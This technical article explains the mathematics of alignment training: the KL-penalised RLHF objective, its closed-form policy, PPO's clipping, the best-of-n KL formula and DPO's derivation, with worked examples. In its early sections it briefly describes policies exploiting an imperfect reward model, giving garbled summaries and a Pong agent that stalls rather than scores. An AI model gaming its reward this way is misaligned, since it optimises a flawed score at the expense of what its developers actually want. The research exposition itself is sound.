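# Do mathematical simplifications of alignment training objectives survive scaling?

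## Alignment training objectives and what surviving scale means

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it to behave as people want. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency, but a model that only continues text may well respond to a question with more questions. To change that, developers write an objective, a formula that scores the model's behaviour, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the score.

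The objective behind most alignment methods takes a lot of compute to optimise directly. Researchers have worked out substitutes by hand that need less, using algebra, inequalities and sampling tricks, or leaving something out. Many date from when models and training runs were far smaller, and responses far shorter, than in late 2026. Whether a substitute still works depends a good deal on what it replaced.

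### The three steps of RLHF

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI version that became the template. OpenAI started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors as labellers.

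Labellers first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The last step, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

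The third step maximises this quantity:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt and y is a response to it. The policy π is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, so π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reward model gives the score r(x, y), and E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model taken after the demonstration step and before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

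Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A policy that picks A 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9. Its KL divergence from the reference is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over its own picks, which is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = 1, the objective is about 0.53, only slightly higher than the reference policy's 0.5, and the best possible policy picks A only about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and the best policy picks A more than 99.9% of the time.

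The KL also depends on the order of the two distributions. The objective uses the "reverse" KL, which averages over the policy's own picks. The "forward" KL, which averages over the reference's picks, is 0.51 in the toy case.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had used the same penalised reward on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and they gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In tasks where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

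The second reason has turned out to be serious. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* trained several summarising policies with different KL coefficients and had people judge the results. Optimising harder against the reward model improved the summaries at first, then made them worse. One policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

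Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks. Increasing the penalty coefficient β did not fully restore the scores and greatly reduced reward. Ouyang and colleagues got better results by adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for predicting pretraining text.

### From comparisons to scores

A labeller who prefers one response to another has not supplied a number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

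P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time, and one that leads by 4 points wins about 98%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labelled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

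Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley–Terry formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They assume that a labeller perceives each response's true reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the formula follows exactly.

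The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a raw score has no absolute meaning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, depends on this property.

The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that. People also disagree with one another, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, which is probably close to the best possible given that much disagreement. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without implying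 that human values are scalar. The objective that later shortcuts try to match is therefore itself an approximation, and a shortcut could match it perfectly and still reproduce all of the reward model's mistakes.

### Online and offline training

Training is online when it keeps drawing new responses from the current policy, and offline when it works from a fixed dataset. In RLHF, the distinction applies both to the responses that labellers compare and to the responses that the policy learns from. InstructGPT's policy learned online, but its comparisons were mostly offline, since most of them involved responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

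The reverse KL term is a reason to train online. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains that estimating it requires samples from the policy being trained, which changes with every update. Estimating forward KL requires only samples from the reference policy, which a developer can generate once and store.

Offline training is much simpler to run, but the stored data may stop resembling what the model now produces. Early experiments with reward models gave some support to this concern. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), reward models fitted only to feedback from the start of training captured just part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that the value of online data for text depended on the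 task. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online version, whose reward model received fresh comparisons throughout training, to the offline version 71% of the time. When the task was to continue a passage in a cheerful style, the two versions tied.

### Why the objective is costly

Nobody can compute either average in the objective exactly, because there are too many possible responses. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, so there are more than 10^112 possible continuations. Training therefore has to rely on samples. The policy generates them one token at a time, and each update to the policy leaves them slightly out of date. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses per run. Reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took OpenAI about 320 GPU-days.

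PPO as used in InstructGPT also takes a lot of memory, because it needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network (or critic), which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. The largest InstructGPT used two networks of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion partly to save compute and partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable.

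The value network reduces noise in the learning signal. A response of several hundred tokens gets a single score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed, and another response to the same prompt may score quite differently by chance. Subtracting the value network's prediction from the score gives an estimate of how much better or worse the response did than expected, which makes parameter updates less noisy. This requires training a second large network alongside the policy.

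In 2022, alignment training used little compute compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces more recent estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the estimated share going to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. If those estimates are roughly right, a shortcut that halved the compute needed for this later training would free more than a quarter of the two companies' compute.

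### Four kinds of simplification

Some simplifications are exact identities, which rewrite a quantity in another form without changing its value. For example, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential function of the reward. Scale cannot make an identity false, but it can undermine the assumptions people make when they use it, such as the assumption that training reaches the best policy.

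A bound is weaker. It replaces a quantity that can't be computed with a computable one that is guaranteed to lie on one side of it. Raising a lower bound raises the minimum the true value can take, but the true value may be far above it. Training can also close that gap without improving the true value. Diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise, rely heavily on such bounds.

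Approximate estimators use a few samples in place of a full average. In the toy case above, the logarithm of π/π_ref is 0.59 whenever the policy picks A and −1.61 whenever it picks B. Over many picks, these values average to the correct KL divergence of 0.37, but any single value may be far off and may even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Other estimators vary less from sample to sample but are wrong on average. Which error does more damage depends on how the training algorithm uses the estimate.

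The most direct simplification is to drop a component. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, has no value network and instead compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Usually no theorem guarantees that training will reach the same result without the dropped component. The case for dropping it is that experiments without it gave equally good results at the model size and training length tested.

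Methods used in practice often combine different kinds of simplification. DPO starts from an exact identity and then drops both the reward model and the sampling of new responses, so if DPO fails, the algebra may not be the cause.

### Three ways to scale, and four ways to survive

"Scale" can refer to model size, the kind of scale for which RLHF has its longest record. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work and found that the gains from RLHF grew with model size, up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is encouraging for the full procedure over a fairly modest range of sizes, but it provides little evidence about any particular simplification.

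Training compute can grow while the model stays the same size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the open model Olmo 3 Think 32B. Its final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and after the release its developers continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. A longer run gives the policy more time to find any flaws in the objective, as the gymnastics summariser did.

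Response length has changed the most. It has grown from 24 tokens in 2019 to between 10,000 and more than 100,000 for hard reasoning problems, according to Lambert. When models work as agents, a single attempt can involve hundreds of steps. Lambert cites one day of a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering.

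Approximation errors compound as responses get longer because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If two pieces of software compute token probabilities that differ by 0.1%, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole response differ by about 2.4% over 24 tokens and by a factor of roughly 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Real discrepancies partly cancel, so this is close to a worst case, but an error too small to notice in 2019 may matter a great deal now.

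"Survive" is ambiguous too. In the plainest sense, a method survives if developers still use it in their largest training runs. Published recipes can settle that, although people also keep methods out of habit or convenience. In a stricter sense, a method survives if it beats its rivals on large models as well as small ones, which takes experiments at several scales to test. A method might also survive by matching the ceiling of the method it replaced, meaning the performance each reaches after training long enough to stop improving. Few groups outside the largest companies can afford to check this. Finally, a mathematical result may survive even if the method built on it does not, when the result remains true and researchers reuse it in a different algorithm.

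A simplification can easily survive in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose a shortcut costs a third as much as full reinforcement learning. On a small model after a day of training, it scores 60 on some test and the full method scores 55. On a large model after a month, the shortcut has levelled off at 74 and the full method at 80. The shortcut no longer ranks first, and it has a lower ceiling. A company might still sensibly use it for its largest model if the money saved buys better data that adds more than 6 points. Years later, after the shortcut has been abandoned, an online algorithm that scores 85 could use the main identity from its derivation.

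## The closed-form policy and PPO's surrogate before 2023

The KL-regularised objective has an exact closed-form solution. Roboticists and control theorists used versions of it years before anyone applied it to language models. It contains a sum that nobody can compute for a real language model, so the first RLHF systems used PPO to search for the best policy by trial and error. Unlike the exact solution, which is an identity, PPO is derived from a bound, and its designers gave up the bound's guarantee to get a practical algorithm.

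### Deriving the closed-form policy

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, works through the derivation line by line. Training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. That divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit inside one average:

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β equals log e^(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

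minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the denominator, but the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Its sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy but not on π, so training can only change the KL term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

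π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the reweighted values are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. C goes from least to most likely, but A is still sampled nearly one time in five. Expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35 and the KL is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always picked C would get a reward of 2, but its KL would be 1.61, leaving an objective of 0.39, which is lower than the untrained reference policy's 0.7.

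For a real model, Z(x) has far too many terms to compute, but comparing two responses does not require it because it cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, the best policy picks C about (0.2/0.5) × 7.39 = 2.96 times as often as A. The 2023 derivation of DPO solves the formula for the reward and then relies on this cancellation.

The reference policy also limits the effect of reward. If it gives a response zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward. If it gives a response a probability of one in a trillion and β = 1, a reward of 2 multiplies the response's probability relative to that of a zero-reward response by only about 7.39.

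### Roots in robotics and control

In 2007, most reinforcement learning algorithms were too slow to control a robot or required it to try random movements, which a physical machine cannot safely do. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) reduced the problem to a kind of regression, extending a framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The robot acts, and a new policy then learns to imitate its actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. In the method's usual form, each action's weight is exp(reward/β), as in the closed-form policy.

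Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) argued in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* that policy improvements often lose information, which causes learning to settle too early on a poor solution. To limit this loss, they added a limit on how far each update can move, measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). This limit leads to an exact formula for the update.

Emanuel Todorov reached similar mathematics from control theory. In Todorov's "linearly solvable" problems, the controller's penalty is the KL divergence between the system's behaviour under control and its behaviour if left alone. The equation for optimal control is normally nonlinear, but taking exponentials makes it linear in these problems. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes the later use of exponentiated rewards in reinforcement learning as a continuation of this work.

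Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to neural networks in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They maximised the expected improvement over the policy that collected the data, while limiting the KL divergence from it. The solution has the same form as π*, with the data-collecting policy as the reference and the advantage in place of the reward. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the value network predicted.

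A neural network can't be set equal to a formula, so Peng and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the stored actions with exponential weights. They compromised by capping weights that were large enough to make training unstable, and by leaving out the partition function, although it varies from one situation to another. Leaving it out makes no difference if the network can fit every situation perfectly, but otherwise it gives extra influence to situations with a large partition function.

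### Reinforcement learning as inference

The closed-form policy has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and divides by a normalising sum. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) builds a general framework on this resemblance. It gives every step an agent takes a yes-or-no label for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to e^r, where r is the step's reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to work, which can be ensured by subtracting the maximum reward from all of them.) Conditioning on every label being "yes" gives the agent's ordinary behaviour, reweighted by the exponential of its total reward.

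The framework needs a correction when the environment is random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second action's average reward is only 0.3, but its average exponentiated reward is 2.91, compared with 2.72 for the safe action, so naive inference ranks it higher. This happens because naive inference treats the random outcome as partly under the agent's control. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy vary. This turns the problem into variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution by maximizing a lower bound, the ELBO.

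This problem does not arise when a language model writes a single response, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, but it often arises when an agent searches the web or calls other software. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the closed form for an agent's whole trajectory, so the identity is still in use, but Levine's warning applies wherever the agent's surroundings are unpredictable.

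*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied this reading to RLHF. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Apart from a constant, the RLHF objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*), so maximizing it fits the policy to that posterior.

This explains why the penalty is there. Without it, even with a perfect reward model, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Researchers had already seen models lose fluency and variety when maximising reward in tasks such as translation, dialogue and code generation.

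Korbak and colleagues also questioned whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for aligning language models. They pointed to a method that gets comparable results without reinforcement learning, by using forward KL to fit a policy to the same kind of target. They also distinguished between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the target in training, which may happen because the network can't represent it. The identity describes only the target, so it doesn't cover the second kind of failure.

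In practice, many runs may stop well short of the closed-form policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. It cites evidence that, at a given distance, the penalty raises the reward-model score but not the true reward.

Korbak and colleagues also noted that their account did not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments by Bai and others. The closed form does predict this in one simple case. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy gains s²/β in reward at a KL of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s · √(2 · KL). But this calculation compares fully trained policies at different values of β, while the experiments followed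 policies during training.

### From TRPO's bound to PPO's clipping

The RLHF penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a frozen reference policy. PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), instead limit how far it moves from the policy that generated the latest batch of samples, because advantages estimated from those samples become unreliable as the policy changes. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, treat TRPO, PPO and advantage-weighted regression as versions of one step, which raises the estimated advantage while penalising KL divergence from the current policy. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that steps of this type have an explicit solution when the regulariser is simple, as KL divergence is.

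Limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the policy moves in total. In the three-response example, five updates with β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, produce the same policy as one update with β = 0.2, and C's probability reaches 99%. RLHF therefore needs its separate penalty even when PPO keeps every update small.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, asked how large an update can safely be. Measuring a new policy's reward exactly means running it, so they used a surrogate, L, which estimates the new policy's reward from the states that the old policy visited. (For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far.) The surrogate is accurate for tiny changes. Larger changes take the policy into different states, and the estimate can mislead. They proved a bound on the damage:

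reward(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. With discount factor γ, a reward 100 steps away counts γ^100 times as much as an immediate one. The two sides are equal when the new policy equals the old one, so any update that raises the right-hand side must raise the true reward by at least as much.

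This guarantee permits only very small updates, as Schulman and colleagues acknowledged. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, and the best update under the bound can shift at most about 0.25% of the probability in any state. C also grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, so longer tasks require even smaller updates. At γ = 1, a common choice for language models, C is infinite and this version of the bound is useless.

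TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed cap on the KL divergence, and it averages the divergence over the states visited instead of taking the maximum over all states. Schulman and colleagues called the average a heuristic, though it performed about as well as the maximum in their experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later provided a guarantee for the averaged version. This guarantee is weaker than the original because it limits how much worse an update can make the policy but doesn't ensure an improvement. Although TRPO has become less popular, its original theory is still used. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from a form of the TRPO bound to train language-model agents.

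TRPO was still complicated, and it did not work with some common network designs, such as a policy and value network that share parameters. A fixed KL penalty was simpler, but no single coefficient suited every problem, or even every stage of one run. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed clipping instead. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

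min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If an action has an advantage of +1, raising its probability by 20% increases the objective to 1.2, and raising it further has no effect on the objective. If an update has cut the action's probability in half, clipping does not apply, so raising the probability again still increases the objective. For an action with an advantage of −1, lowering the probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further.

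The clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped surrogate. But the surrogate only estimates the true reward, so being below it doesn't guarantee anything about the policy's performance. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) says that the common form of PPO, which has no KL term, does not generally optimize a lower bound on performance, and that the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies.

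The case for clipping was therefore experimental. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty 0.74, and a version with neither −0.39.

On 49 Atari games, the result depended on the measure of success. PPO won 30 games on average reward over all of training, while ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 18. On average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. PPO learned faster, but these results gave no sign that it would eventually perform better than ACER.

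### The code-level details behind PPO's gains

Three years later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that clipping was probably not the main reason for PPO's advantage over TRPO. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out. It rescaled rewards, for example, lowered the learning rate during training, and set the networks' initial weights in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. They also tested PPO with clipping turned off. The average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks were:

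| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code-level details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the details improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, while switching between the two algorithms made a difference of less than 5%. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat standard PPO by 28%.

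In the study by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO without clipping was indistinguishable from the full algorithm on Humanoid and roughly so on Hopper, but it scored 13% lower on Walker2d, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. The unclipped version also had a tuning advantage, because they searched for its best combination of details and gave standard PPO the usual ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it summarises the study as finding the two versions indistinguishable.

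Tuning probably explains much of why removing clipping was disastrous in 2017 but nearly harmless in 2020. The unclipped version's best policy learning rate was less than a fifth of standard PPO's on Walker2d and less than a seventh on Humanoid. These smaller steps apparently provided much of the limit on policy changes that clipping was supposed to provide.

Clipping does not strictly keep the policy's probability ratios within the limit. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each update, so the first step is the same with or without clipping and can push a ratio past the limit. If this happens in the direction the advantage favours, the clipped objective is flat and does not pull the ratio back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios in their PPO runs consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

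These experiments used small networks and simulated robots, and some implementation details, such as normalising sensor readings, have no direct equivalent in text, so the results don't settle how much clipping contributes to RLHF. But they show that a difference in performance between two algorithms can come mostly from differences in their code, which is a reason for caution about later claims that one alignment method beats another.

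### Best-of-n sampling

Some of the same projects also used best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. To compare this method fairly with reinforcement learning, researchers calculated how far it moves from the reference policy, using a simple formula for the KL divergence: log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms.

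The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by reward. Let u be a response's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1. If every response is very unlikely, a single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws then has density n · u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from a single draw is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

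Several papers, including OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, treated the result as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

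The formula is nearly right when no single response is likely. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long, varied responses usually meet this condition, so in this case longer responses improve the approximation.

Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward. This assumption fails when the reward only records whether an answer passed or failed. If half of a model's responses pass, the true KL is again at most 0.69 nats, regardless of their length.

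Since the formula can only overstate the KL, it made best-of-n look less efficient than it was. Even so, several studies had found that best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same estimated KL. Later theoretical work by Yang and others, which Beirami and colleagues cite, showed that best-of-n approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, which the closed-form policy achieves. The two are already close in the three-response example, where best-of-2 earns an average reward of 1.11 at a KL of 0.14 and the closed-form policy earns 1.13 at the same KL.

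## The derivation of DPO in 2023 and the assumptions it needs

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) avoided computing the partition function by fitting the policy directly to comparisons between responses. Their method, DPO, leads to the same policy as RLHF under certain assumptions.

### Reading the closed form backwards

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues started with a policy and asked which reward would make it the best one. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives

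r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term, the implicit reward, is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does and negative for responses it makes less likely. The second term contains the partition function and is the same for every response to a given prompt.

In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. These six probabilities are enough to calculate the implicit rewards, which are log(0.179/0.5) = −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so each implicit reward is too low by 1.03, which is log Z. But the gap between C and A is 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, which equals the true gap.

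The Bradley–Terry model needs only this gap. Substituting the formula for r into it gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The two β · log Z(x) terms have opposite signs, so they cancel. In the example, the formula predicts that labellers prefer C to A about 88% of the time, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards as log-ratios does not exclude any reward functions, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Adding the same number to every reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, and each family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one log-ratio. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

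### The loss and its gradient

A developer does not have π* but can put the policy under training in its place and adjust it until the formula predicts the labellers' choices. If y_w is the response a labeller chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for that pair is

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. It can be written in a few lines of code. Training needs two networks, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs four.

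The gradient of the loss shows what each update does:

−β · w · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ), where w = σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The weight w is the probability of the wrong choice under the current policy's implicit rewards, so pairs that the policy ranks badly have more influence. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so w is 0.5 for every pair.

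The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose labellers compare C with A many times and choose C 88% of the time. Once the implicit reward gap reaches 2, each comparison that C won pushes the gap up with weight 0.12, and each one that A won pushes it down with weight 0.88. On average, the upward and downward pushes both equal 0.88 × 0.12, so they cancel and the gap stays at its true value.

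Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's weight. When summarizing Reddit posts, a model trained this way produced text such as "girl when when when when".

### The experiments of 2023

The cleanest test used GPT-2-large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, to write positive film reviews from their first few words. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure each method's reward at each KL distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so this result suggests that PPO failed to reach it.

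The summarisation experiment used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, trained on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). PPO's performance fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's was much steadier. In a direct comparison with a sample of 272, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

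The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. It had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on this dataset, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded it.

These results made a good case for DPO as a low-compute method for small models. They are weaker evidence that it beats PPO, since PPO's performance depends heavily on tuning and implementation details. Rafailov and colleagues left scaling DPO to models "orders of magnitude larger" for future work.

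### Bradley–Terry preferences and the IPO objection

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy network can represent the best policy, the data covers the relevant responses, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first released in October 2023, that the two methods have the same optimum as long as some finite set of rewards fits the data best. But this shared optimum may be poor. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and compare each pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and both methods return the reference policy.

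The methods diverge when no finite rewards fit best, which happens if one response always beats another. Under Bradley–Terry, a 100% win rate requires an infinite reward gap. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect. The gradient keeps widening the gap, though more weakly as the gap grows, because no comparison favors the losing response.

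Real preferences are rarely so uniform, but small samples often make them look that way. If labellers would choose one response 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time. A pair that only one labeller has judged always looks deterministic. Fitting such pairs can require large changes to the model's probabilities. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, predicting a choice with 99% confidence means multiplying the odds between the two responses by about 10^20.

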